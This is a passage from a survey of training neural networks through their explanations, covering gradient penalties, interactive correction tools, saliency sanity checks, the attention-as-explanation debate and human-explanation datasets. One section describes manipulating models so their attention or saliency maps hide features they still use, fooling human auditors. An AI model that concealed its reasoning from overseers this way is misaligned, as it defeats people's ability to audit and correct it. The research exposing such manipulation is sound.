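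In the gene experiment, the network trained with the gene map predicted drug response significantly better than an ordinary one. As a control, the researchers replaced the map with a randomised one, and the improvement disappeared, so it came from the biological information in the map and not just from adding a penalty. Applying the same map to plain input gradients did not significantly help either, which suggests that the better explanation method also mattered.

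The other priors had drawbacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the smoothness prior lowered accuracy from 93% to 85%, but it made the network more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one on very noisy images. When Erion and colleagues allowed accuracy to fall by only about one percentage point, the gain in robustness was modest.

### Penalising concepts instead of pixels

All of these methods explain a classification by highlighting parts of the image, but the highlighting doesn't show which property of those parts the model used. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) trained a network on coloured digits and looked at the saliency map for a 0 that it had misclassified as a 9. The map correctly highlighted the digit, but the mistake came from the digit's colour, and a mask can't cover the colour without also covering the shape.

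Stammer and colleagues built a dataset, CLEVR-Hans, to study this. It consists of computer-generated scenes of simple solids, and a scene belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training and validation scenes but can be any colour in the test scenes. An ordinary image network scored 99.6% on the validation scenes and 70.3% on the test scenes. They then trained the network so that its saliency maps would highlight the right objects. The maps improved visibly, but test accuracy only reached 70.8%.

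Their alternative model works in two stages. The first turns the picture into a table that lists each object's shape, size, colour and material. The second classifies the scene from the table, so a trainer can penalise it for using an entry such as "grey". The model's accuracy on the test scenes rose from 81.7% to 91.3% when training pushed its explanations towards the true rules for each class. A single instruction never to use the colour grey, applied to every scene with Ross's penalty, raised accuracy on the first class from 53.0% to 83.5%.

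The comparison somewhat favours concepts. The researchers had given the first stage a great deal of extra supervision by training it on scenes with every object labelled, and feedback that contains the true class rules comes close to giving away the answer. In a larger version with seven classes, correcting the saliency maps improved the result from 84.5% to 89.3%. Still, the instruction about grey shows the real advantage of concepts, because it took one sentence and a pixel mask could not have expressed it.

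### Saliency-R1: rewarding a model for looking in the right place

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. Such a model can write sensible reasoning while making little use of the image. Gong and colleagues first trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, on about 273,000 examples of written reasoning. They then used 8,080 questions, each with a box around the part of the image needed for the answer.

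Their saliency map measures how much each patch of the image contributes directly to the words of the answer, counting only what passes through the written reasoning. To do this, it multiplies the attention that the reasoning pays to the image by the attention that the answer pays to the reasoning. The score is then

alignment = saliency inside the box / saliency in the whole image.

Because this is a proportion, it avoids one of Ross's objections to rewarding relevance, that someone would have to decide how large the saliency of a relevant region should be.

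The model writes eight responses to each question. Each gets 1 point for a correct answer, 1 point for the right format and between 0 and 1 for alignment, and training makes the responses with above-average totals more likely. If all eight are correct and well formatted, only alignment affects which ones become more likely. For example, two correct, well-formatted responses with 20% and 30% of their saliency inside the box would score 2.2 and 2.3.

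The fairest comparison is with the same training minus the alignment reward, and the larger model averaged about 1.5 percentage points more with that reward across nine benchmarks. Over half of the gain came from SalBench, which tests whether models can spot the odd one out in a picture. On the other eight, the average gain was about 0.8 points. Training on alignment alone, with no reward for correct answers, scored only 0.6 points lower than training with the full reward. The share of saliency inside the box rose from 19% in the original model to 30% with the full reward, but training without the alignment reward also raised it to 25%.

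It is less clear whether the model came to rely on the marked regions. Gong and colleagues tested their saliency maps by deleting the highlighted pixels and found them about as faithful as the best alternatives, but they ran that test on the original model, before the reward could affect the maps. Their closest test after training was to add visual noise to the images. Noise inside the boxes hurt the trained model more than the original, which suggests that it had come to depend more on those regions. They also report that noise outside the boxes hurt it less, but in their figures the trained model lost at least as much accuracy as the original. Training seems to have made the model rely more on the marked regions without making it rely less on the rest of the image.

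Gong and colleagues varied the saliency method and removed parts of the reward, but every version that rewarded saliency used the human boxes. They did not run a control with random or irrelevant boxes, so the gain could come from concentrating on any small region, even the wrong one. This is plausible because Friedrich and colleagues found that Rieger's penalty improved accuracy on Decoy MNIST almost as much with arbitrary masks as with correct ones.

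## People correcting models through their explanations

Penalising a network for using the wrong features requires knowing in advance which features are wrong. Alternatively, a person can correct the model's explanations after it has been trained. The program displays a prediction and an explanation, the person points out what is wrong with the explanation, and the program uses the feedback to change the model. The process then repeats with new predictions and explanations.

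The idea comes from research on human-computer interaction, where the person making corrections was usually an ordinary user. A spam filter, for example, lets its user mark a message as not spam but not explain why. In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (2007), Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues had people think aloud to find out how users might give a learning program advice. A year later, in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues summarized the group's earlier findings that people willingly gave plenty of detailed feedback and that learning algorithms could probably use some of it.

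### Explanatory debugging

*Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) tested whether such feedback improves a model. The paper's program, AutoCoder, helps researchers label segments of transcripts, for example as "seeking information". Once the user has labelled a few segments, AutoCoder predicts labels for the rest and lists the words and punctuation that most influenced each prediction. The user can delete a reason from the list or add one by highlighting words in the transcript.

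Seventy-four people with no background in machine learning each tried two of four versions. To isolate the effect of their reasons, the researchers compared a model trained on each person's labels and reasons with one trained on the labels alone. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model raises false alarms or misses cases. With one version, the reasons raised F1 by 18% on average, though individual results ranged from a 33% loss to a 204% gain. With the other three, F1 did not change significantly, and many of the corrections made the model worse.

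The successful version had a chart of the program's confidence in each prediction and another comparing how often the user and the program had used each label. A version with these charts and extra detail about the program's logic did not significantly help, perhaps because so many displays confused people. The charts also had unintended effects on users. One participant reported, "I felt like I HAD to agree with the program", and another tried to use all the labels equally often.

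### EluciDebug

The best-known study of this kind is *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015). It argues that explanations should be truthful and complete without overwhelming users, and that users should be able to act on them, see the effect of any change at once and undo it. The study's program, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. For each message, it shows the words behind the prediction, with more influential words in larger type. A bar chart shows how strongly each word in the model's vocabulary points to each topic. Users can add or remove words, or drag a bar up or down.

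This is possible because the classifier, naive Bayes, is simple. It estimates the probability of word w in a message on topic c as

Pr(w | c) = (p_wc + F_wc) / Σₓ (p_xc + F_xc),

where F_wc is the number of times the word appears in the training messages on that topic, and the sum runs over all the words in the vocabulary. The term p_wc is normally 1, which keeps unseen words from having a probability of zero. Dragging a word's bar up increases p_wc, as if the word had appeared more often. The program also rescales p_wc as new messages arrive, so that the user's correction doesn't fade.

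The classifier started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people had half an hour to improve it with EluciDebug, while a comparison group of 37 used a version without explanations and could only label messages. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about how a classifier of this kind would sort 12 short messages, and why. The EluciDebug group scored 15.8 out of 24, 52% higher than the comparison group's 10.4.

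That figure probably overstates how much people had learned. Most of the difference came from questions about words with no obvious link to the topic, and for this test the researchers gave only the EluciDebug group a list of the classifier's important words. Neither group understood that the number of messages in each folder also affects the prediction, and the EluciDebug group averaged 1.8 points out of 8 on questions about this.

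The EluciDebug group's classifiers were also better, averaging an F1 of 0.85 against 0.77. They had labelled 47 messages each and made about 60 changes to the words, while the comparison group had labelled 182 messages. But the comparison group's classifier could use only ten words at a time, which the program chose. When the researchers retrained both groups' classifiers using every word in the labelled messages, the comparison group's scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87.

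This second analysis used only the labels and ignored people's changes to the words. The EluciDebug group's 47 labels therefore produced slightly better classifiers when used alone with a full vocabulary than when combined with a short list of words that people had carefully corrected. Explanations still helped people use limited effort well, since the EluciDebug group's classifiers were at least as good as the others after any given number of actions. Explanations seem most useful when there are few examples to label.

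### Turning a correction into training examples

A neural network has no separate weight for each word that a user could adjust. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) avoided this problem by turning users' corrections into training data. Its method, CAIPI, picks an unlabelled example likely to be informative, such as one the model is unsure about, and shows the user the model's prediction with an explanation from LIME. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the correct label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks that part. CAIPI then adds copies of the example to the training data, keeping the label but changing the marked part.

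Suppose a classifier separates shirts from shoes using two numbers, s for how shirt-like the outline is and g for the shade of a patch in the corner. In the training pictures, g is 1 for every shirt and −1 for every shoe. The classifier has learned the score 0.3s + 0.9g, and a positive score means "shirt". A shirt with s = 1 and g = 1 scores 1.2, so the prediction is right, but LIME shows that the patch contributed most of the score. The user marks the patch, and CAIPI adds two copies labelled "shirt", one with g = 0 and one with g = −1. They score 0.3 and −0.6, so the classifier misclassifies the second. Retraining can fix this by moving the weight from the patch to the outline. If the score becomes 1.2s, the original and both copies score 1.2.

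Teso and Kersting tried this on pictures of clothing with patches like those in Decoy MNIST. Without corrections, a network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, about the same as Ross's gradient penalty. One copy may not be quite enough because the patch still indicates the label in at least half of the training pictures.

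In this test, a program, not a user, correctly marked the patch in every training picture. Another simulated test used the colour images that a model can classify by either the corners or the top row. Corrections steered an SVM that favours a few features towards whichever rule the researchers chose. They had little effect on an SVM that spreads its weight over many features, because a correction can only work if the model is able to learn what the user means.

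### Sugar beet leaves

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the method to a real scientific problem. They used a camera that records many wavelengths to photograph discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some from plants infected with a fungus. A network distinguished healthy discs from infected ones with 99% accuracy, even though only about half of the infected discs had visible spots.

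The result looked too good. Heat maps showed that, for infected discs, the network relied on the agar, the jelly on which the discs lay, and ignored plainly visible disease spots. This also worked on the test images because the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently.

A plant biologist examined the explanations and decided that the background is never a valid reason. The researchers turned her rule into a mask for every image and retrained the network with a version of the gradient penalty. Accuracy fell to 95%, but the heat maps now highlighted the leaf and often the spots.

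There were no test images without the flaw, so the researchers made some by replacing the background with a uniform colour. When they used the average colour of the whole image, the original network scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the corrected one scored 82%. When they used the average colour of the background, the original scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. The corrected network still did worse than on the unaltered images, perhaps because it still relied partly on the background or because the altered images looked unnatural. A second network, trained on ordinary colour photographs, continued to use the background to some extent under every setting the researchers tried.

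The biologist contributed a single rule, and the researchers simulated the rest of the interaction. This used the expert's time efficiently, but it was possible only because the same objection applied to every image.

### Switching off hidden features

Another way to avoid correcting examples one by one is to ask people about parts of the network. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, did this with text classifiers that summarise each text as 30 numbers, called hidden features. The last layer turns these features, f, into a probability for each class:

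p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b).

W contains each feature's weight for each class, b is a set of constants, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Q starts as a table of ones and multiplies W entry by entry, so changing a feature's column in Q to zeros disables that feature.

For each feature, FIND draws a word cloud of the phrases that activate it most, and ten crowd workers choose the class that the cloud suggests. If the majority chooses a different class from the one the feature supports in the network, FIND switches the feature off. It then retrains the last layer.

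In one experiment, classifiers had learned to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism partly by the writers' names, such as Keith and Schneider. The workers' answers switched off about 14 of the 30 features. F1 then fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts from the same source, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages from elsewhere, where the names didn't help.

Gender bias was harder to remove. On short biographies of surgeons and nurses, the workers' choices reduced the gap between men and women in one kind of error from 0.338 to 0.149. In abusive language detection, where the classifiers tended to flag harmless texts about women as abusive, the workers' choices made the bias worse.

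Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". The workers had correctly matched the word clouds for these features to the abusive class, so the question they were asked could not expose the problem. One annotator then switched off every feature that involved gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced the bias on all but one measure but lowered F1 by up to 4%. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues acknowledge that features that detect both useful and harmful patterns are difficult to handle, because switching them off removes both.

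### Real users and simulated ones

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveyed 15 studies on how people can correct language-processing models through explanations. Real people gave the feedback in ten studies, and a program simulated it in four, including CAIPI. The remaining study did not report which method it used.

Even the studies with real people often tested the methods on easy problems. Five of the 15 used the same collection of newsgroup posts, in which the misleading clues include punctuation that a developer could simply delete beforehand. Only two used pretrained language models, which already dominated the field. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also found no wide use of these methods outside research.

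Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods for correcting image classifiers. They involved no users but simulated careless feedback. When the masks covered only half of each patch in Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty still raised accuracy by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 19.9 for complete masks. CAIPI's altered copies raised it by only 6.7 points, compared with 20 for complete masks, because part of the patch remained in every copy. When the masks covered an arbitrary area, one of the other methods lowered accuracy by 22 points.

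These tests simulate careless users but not users who misunderstand the problem. A simulated user who marks only half of the patch still knows that the patch is the problem, whereas the people using AutoCoder often gave reasons that made the model worse.

### Trusting the explanation too much

A person who corrects a model's explanations has to assume that they describe the model accurately. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a program that was apparently learning to classify small black-and-white images. The program made the same predictions in all three sessions, but the explanations differed. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the program had learned the correct rule. That share rose to 65% when the explanations highlighted the right pixels and fell to 12% when they highlighted the wrong ones.

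Schramowski and colleagues repeated the study with 106 people and again found that wrong explanations reduced trust even when the predictions were correct. Losing trust is sensible if the explanations are faithful. But the researchers had simulated the program's learning, so the highlighted pixels did not come from a real model, yet they still affected people's trust. Neither study let participants correct anything, so both are evidence about trust, not about whether people can repair a model.

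Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite research in which more detailed explanations led users to agree with wrong predictions. They also cite an experiment by Donald Honeycutt and colleagues in which giving feedback lowered people's trust in a system whether or not the system improved. Trust is therefore a poor guide to whether a correction has worked.

### Local corrections and hidden errors

A user corrects one example at a time, but each correction affects the whole model. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn that a series of corrections can make the model worse overall, even if each one improves a prediction. To help prevent this, AutoCoder displayed how many segments each reason would affect, but many users found the display unhelpful, and one commented, "The number in the circle means nothing to me." EluciDebug's undo button helps only if the user notices that something has gone wrong, which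 usually requires labelled examples that the user has not been working on.

Users also cannot correct an error that the explanation doesn't show. Repeating the cycle of explanation and correction sometimes reveals a hidden error. When Friedrich and colleagues trained a network to ignore the coloured patches in skin photographs, its heat maps showed that it was also using the dark corners of the pictures, which nobody had known about. But on Decoy MNIST, the kind of heat map used for the sugar beet leaves failed to highlight the grey patch, even though their uncorrected network's poor test accuracy showed that the network was relying on the patch.

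Explanation methods can also give conflicting results about whether a correction has worked. After training with the gradient penalty, input gradients no longer highlighted any of the patch, while LIME still highlighted 32% of its area, down from 60%. Test accuracy had fully recovered, so LIME may have been wrong. But a user with only one explanation method and no test data free of the flaw could not tell whether the correction had worked.

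## Corrected explanations that did not correct the model

Someone who corrects a model through its explanations hopes that the explanations will improve, the model will stop relying on the wrong features, and it will do better on new data as a result. Work published between 2018 and 2021 showed that these changes do not always occur together. Accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to the correction, and an explanation can improve while the model still relies on the wrong features.

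### Random regions worked as well as human ones

In visual question answering, a model answers a written question about a picture. It can often guess the answer from the question alone, so researchers built a dataset, VQA-CPv2, in which the usual answers differ between the training and test questions. For example, the more common answer to yes-or-no questions is "no" in training and "yes" in the test. An ordinary model scored 40.1% on the test questions. HINT, which rewards a network for attending to the regions people consider relevant, raised this to 48.2%.

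HINT works with the sensitivity of an answer a to an image region vᵢ,

S(a, vᵢ) = (∇ P(a | image, question))ᵀ 1,

where the gradient is taken over the numbers that describe the region, and multiplying by a vector of ones adds its entries up. Training penalises the network if ranking the regions by S gives a different order from the human ranking.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the human rankings mattered by replacing them with wrong ones. When they reversed the human scores, so that the least relevant regions counted as the most relevant, HINT reached 48.0%. With random scores it reached 48.1%, even when they drew new ones on every pass through the training data. A related method, SCR, reached between 49.1% and 49.2% whichever regions it used. None of the differences between human, reversed and random regions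 was statistically significant.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. HINT lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0% to 73.9%, which suggests it had weakened the habit of guessing from the question. Suppose 70% of yes-or-no answers are "no" in training but only 30% are in the test. A model that always answers "no" scores 30% on the test. If something disrupts this habit so much that the model answers at random, its test score rises to 50%, although it still doesn't use the picture.

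The results by question type fit this account. HINT raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, and using random regions instead raised it to about 67%. On questions with numerical answers, which depend heavily on finding things in the picture, HINT raised accuracy only from 12.0% to 13.8%. On another dataset, where training and test answers follow the same pattern, it lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

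If disrupting the habit is enough, a method should work without marked image regions. Shrestha and colleagues therefore added a loss term that pushes the scores of all answers, correct or not, towards zero. With the term applied to just 1% of the training examples, the model reached 48.9% accuracy without any human annotation of the images.

They also checked how often a correct answer depended on the right part of the picture. For 70.24% of HINT's correct answers and 80.22% of SCR's, the most influential region was not among the three that people had ranked most relevant. Both shares were higher when the methods were given wrong regions, so the human rankings did shift the networks' sensitivities somewhat, but this did not produce the gain in accuracy. The check relies on gradients, so it may misjudge some answers.

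A control with random or reversed annotations takes little effort to run, and it can also support a method, as it did with Erion and colleagues' gene map.

### Better diagnoses with worse heat maps

Shrestha and colleagues showed that accuracy could improve without correct regions. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, a study of chest X-rays, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) asked whether networks that do better on new data also have better heat maps, and initially expected that they would.

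One of their tasks was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays taken in one of two views, front to back or back to front. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one view, and in the test data 90% came from the other. An ordinary network learned to use the view and had a test AUC of 0.20, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the view was unrelated to the disease, the same kind of network reached 0.76.

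The training images came with boxes around the signs of pneumonia. The researchers' own method, ActDiff, shuffles the pixels outside the boxes and compares the network's internal response to the altered image with its response to the original. It minimises

L = L_clf + λ‖o(x_masked) − o(x)‖₂,

where L_clf is the ordinary classification loss, o(x) is the list of numbers that a late layer computes from image x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A network whose response changes when the background is scrambled must be using the background, so the penalty discourages this.

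ActDiff raised the test AUC from 0.20 to 0.68. To see whether the heat maps had improved too, the researchers took the most strongly highlighted pixels, as many as the boxes contained, and divided the area shared with the boxes by the area covered by either. They did this with three kinds of heat map, and the overlap fell in all of them: from 0.10 to 0.08 with input gradients, from 0.05 to 0.02 with integrated gradients, and from 0.08 to 0.04 when they covered parts of the image and recorded the effect. (At one point Viviano and colleagues describe a minor increase, but their figures show a decrease.)

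GradMask, which penalizes gradients outside the boxes, instead produced the best overlap with input gradients, 0.17, but an AUC of only 0.49. Ross's penalty barely changed either measure.

In a test on artificial images, networks had to tell whether a picture contained one cross or two. A small box in one of the bottom corners gave away the answer during training but indicated the wrong answer afterwards. The ordinary network relied entirely on the box. Across repeated training runs, the networks whose heat maps overlapped most with the crosses also classified new pictures most accurately.

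The difference probably arose because the misleading feature in the artificial images had a fixed place. An X-ray's view affects the whole picture, including the lungs, so a network can use it without relying on anything outside the boxes. Viviano and colleagues add that a network may learn a pattern from inside the boxes and then respond to similar patterns elsewhere. Its heat map would then look wrong even though it had learned something useful.

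They limit their conclusions because the pneumonia task had only 2,696 training images, the shift between training and test data was large and artificial, and every method they tried used masks. They say that stronger conclusions need tests in other settings, and that methods without masks might show a closer link between heat maps and accuracy. When the view was unrelated to the disease, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60.

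### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

The method used to draw a heat map can also make it a poor one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what a network has learned. One replaces the trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down. This destroys what the network learned, so its maps should change. The other trains a network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

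Plain input gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, a popular method that computes gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, failed. Its maps stayed practically the same however many layers the researchers randomised. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. People could easily take such a map for a sensible explanation, because they expect a classifier to rely on an object's outlines.

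Methods that multiply the gradient by the input still showed the shape of a bird in a picture after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, changed almost at once. The shape survives because these methods compute the explanation for pixel i as xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, xᵢ is zero everywhere except on the digit, so the map will show the digit whatever the gradient is.

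Researchers still use these tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the layers of a new image classifier, finds that the maps change a great deal, and concludes that they highlight what the model really sees. That conclusion is too strong, because Adebayo and colleagues designed the tests to rule out bad methods, and a map can depend on a network's weights and still misrepresent how the network uses the image.

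### The dispute over attention

In language processing, many researchers took their explanations from a part of the network called attention. A typical text classifier of the late 2010s turned each word t into a vector hₜ, gave each vector a weight αₜ, with the weights adding up to 1, and based its prediction on the weighted sum

h_α = Σₜ αₜhₜ.

Highlighting the words with the largest weights gives a heat map without extra computation. Wallace, who helped build the 2016 network that learned sentence weights from human highlights, was among those who had presented such weights as a way to interpret a model.

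*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this view. In a recurrent network, which reads the text word by word in both directions before applying attention, the attention weights agreed only loosely with other measures of importance. On film reviews, their average rank correlation with input gradients was 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation was about 0.65.

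"Attention is not Explanation" searched trained networks for different attention weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and an alternative set highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with both. Such alternatives were easy to find for most datasets. The main exception was a task in which a few words in a patient's record reveal a diagnosis of diabetes.

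This is possible in a recurrent network because each hₜ can carry information about the whole text. If u holds the final layer's weights, the score is Σₜ αₜ(u · hₜ). Suppose u · hₜ is −4.6 at every word once the network has read the review. The score is then −4.6, a probability of 0.01, whatever the attention weights are. A reader could not learn from a highlight on "waste" which word produced the negative verdict.

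Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. They argued that the trained network computes its own weights and would never have produced the ones that Jain and Wallace inserted separately for each review. They also held that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding another explanation does not make it false.

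Wiegreffe and Pinter found that on two collections of news texts, a network forced to weight every word equally did almost as well as one with ordinary attention, so those datasets could not be used to test whether attention explains a model's predictions. On the other four datasets, they trained whole networks to copy the original network's predictions while making their attention as different as possible. This also produced networks with similar predictions but different attention, though their weights usually differed less from the original ones than Jain and Wallace's had.

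Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simple classifier that handles each word separately. On film reviews, it reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to produce different ones. This shows that the original weights contain information about which words matter for the task. But a word can be useful to another classifier even if the original network didn't rely on it, so this is weaker evidence of faithfulness. They concluded that, given their results, anyone looking for a single faithful interpretation in attention weights should be cautious.

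In an online reply, Jain agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes but asked whether attention reveals which one the model used. He also agreed that the attention mechanism as a whole matters more than any single heat map, but asked why papers then display heat maps for a few examples.

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews a large literature whose answers to that question vary with the task and the kind of network. The evidence it cites against attention includes Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith's finding that deleting the words with the most attention changed a model's decision less often than deleting the words with the largest gradients. Grimsley and colleagues (2020) argued from the philosophy of science that attention layers cannot provide causal explanations of how a model handles text, though they could support other kinds of explanation.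 *Order in the Court* (2021) reports a more practical objection from Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova, who asked why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when saliency methods already exist.

The two sides eventually wrote a joint account, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023). They agreed that attention in recurrent networks can be a faithful explanation under some conditions, and that researchers must evaluate faithfulness and plausibility separately. They also thought the original question had lost much of its practical importance. A language model with 13 billion parameters has about 160,000 attention patterns for a text of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), so attention is no longer very useful for explaining a single output, although it still helps researchers study how such models work in general.

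*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines why language models sometimes use a word their instructions forbid, treats attention with similar caution. The models paid almost the same attention to the forbidden word whether or not they went on to use it. The paper describes attention as a sign of where information is routed, which does not establish that the model uses that information.

### Hiding a feature from the explanation

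Jain and Wallace had inserted attention weights into trained networks. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when training discourages attention to particular words. They trained networks to distinguish biographies of surgeons from biographies of other physicians. Most surgeons in the data were men and most other physicians were women, so words such as "he" and "Ms." helped. A recurrent network classified 96.4% of the biographies correctly and gave these words 50.3% of its attention. Without gender words in the data, accuracy was 93.3%.

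The researchers then penalized the network for attending to gender words. The share of attention on those words fell to 0.08%, so anyone inspecting the heat maps would think the penalty had worked completely. But accuracy stayed at 96.4%, about three points above what the network could achieve without gender words, so it was evidently still using them.

A simpler task made this more obvious. The network had to identify a person's gender from a biography, and the labels came from the pronouns. It scored 100% with pronouns and 63.3% without them. After training with the penalty, it still scored 100% while placing almost no attention on the pronouns. It had passed their information to the vectors of neighbouring words before applying attention. Networks that could not do this tended to make the pronouns' vectors larger, which offset their small attention weights.

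The penalty sometimes reduced accuracy. When the researchers penalised attention to the only sentence that revealed whether a film review was positive, the recurrent network's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%. BERT, a larger pretrained language model, kept its accuracy of about 91%.

Pruthi and colleagues designed their penalty to deceive, but it has the same general form as ordinary attention supervision, in which developers add a loss term so that attention follows, for example, readers' eye movements or the known links between words in a translation. Both terms depend only on the attention weights. The penalty does not require the network to keep using gender, but gender words improve accuracy, which the ordinary loss rewards. Because the penalty disappears once the weights are small, training can reduce the weights and keep the accuracy by moving the information elsewhere. A developer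 who sincerely wanted the network to ignore gender could add the same penalty and get the same result. Researchers later found similar effects when they trained on language models' written reasoning.

Ross's penalty is harder to satisfy in this way, because an input gradient covers every route from a word to the output, including routes through neighbouring words. But gradient-based explanations can also be manipulated. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained image classifiers so that their saliency maps highlighted irrelevant areas, which lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. This worked even with Grad-CAM, which passes Adebayo's tests. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that if realistic inputs occupy only a small part of the space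 of possible inputs, every classifier has a counterpart that gives the same outputs on all realistic inputs but can have almost any chosen explanation.

Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether people would notice. They showed three graduate students 50 biographies with the original network's attention highlighted, and the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated attention, they judged that it had influenced 0%. They rated the manipulated highlights as nearly as trustworthy as the originals, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00, probably because relevant words such as "medicine" were still highlighted. The study was very small, but the students agreed almost perfectly. An auditor who could run the network could have used a better test, changing "Ms." to "Mr." and checking whether the prediction changed.

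## Datasets of human explanations for language tasks

Until the late 2010s, researchers who wanted to train a language model on people's reasons usually had to collect those reasons themselves, as Zaidan and colleagues did for film reviews. Ready-made datasets then became common. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) lists 65 datasets with human explanations, all but one in English. Researchers use them to give a model extra training, to teach it to explain itself, or to provide a standard for judging its explanations.

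Most of these datasets contain highlighted words, free text or both. Free text can express things that highlights can't. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) point out that if a model highlights "woman" and "person", a reader can't tell whether it has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman.

### e-SNLI

Camburu and colleagues added explanations to SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 pairs of sentences. A model has to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the pair is "neutral". In one pair, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is that an adult is walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and the explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

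Crowd workers saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. The explanation had to make sense by itself, so "Anyone can knit, not just women" was better than "It cannot be inferred they are women".

For neutral pairs, workers could highlight words only in the hypothesis, which makes those highlights a poor standard for judging a model. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a premise about a shirtless man in white shorts and a hypothesis that he is running on the sidewalk. The pair is neutral because the premise doesn't mention running, which highlighting words can't show.

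Some workers filled in templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues used a program to find these explanations, 11% of the total, and had them rewritten. They then measured an error rate of 9.6% in a sample of 1,000 explanations. The rate was 19.6% where the premise implied the hypothesis, partly because workers often gave only one of several necessary reasons. *NILE* (2020), a later system trained on the data, also drops every explanation that contains the whole premise or hypothesis, leaving about 532,000 training examples.

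Wiegreffe and Marasović worry that small groups of annotators may leave their personal habits in a dataset, and they cite e-SNLI's reported average of 860 explanations per worker. That average cannot be right, because at that rate the 6,325 workers would have written 5.4 million explanations, about nine times as many as the dataset contains.

### CoS-E

In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected human explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

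For the CoS-E dataset, workers saw the correct answer and the prompt "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" They highlighted words in the question and wrote at least four words of their own. The first version covers 8,560 questions with three choices each, and the later version 1.11 covers 10,962 with five.

The checks were looser than for e-SNLI, and poor explanations got through. In version 1.11, Wiegreffe and Marasović found the sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" attached to 529 different questions, probably by a single worker. "Health complications" appears 134 times, once as the reason for filling a printer with ink. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reported that about 20% of the explanations in the later version were irrelevant duplicates, so they used the first version.

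Workers in both projects explained labels that someone else had chosen. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that if a worker disagreed with a label, the explanation may be only a guess. They recommend asking workers whether they accept the label, and having other people edit the explanations afterwards.

### ERASER and its two scores

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put seven datasets with human highlights into a common format so that researchers could compare methods. It left out the free-text explanations.

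| Dataset | Task | Examples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
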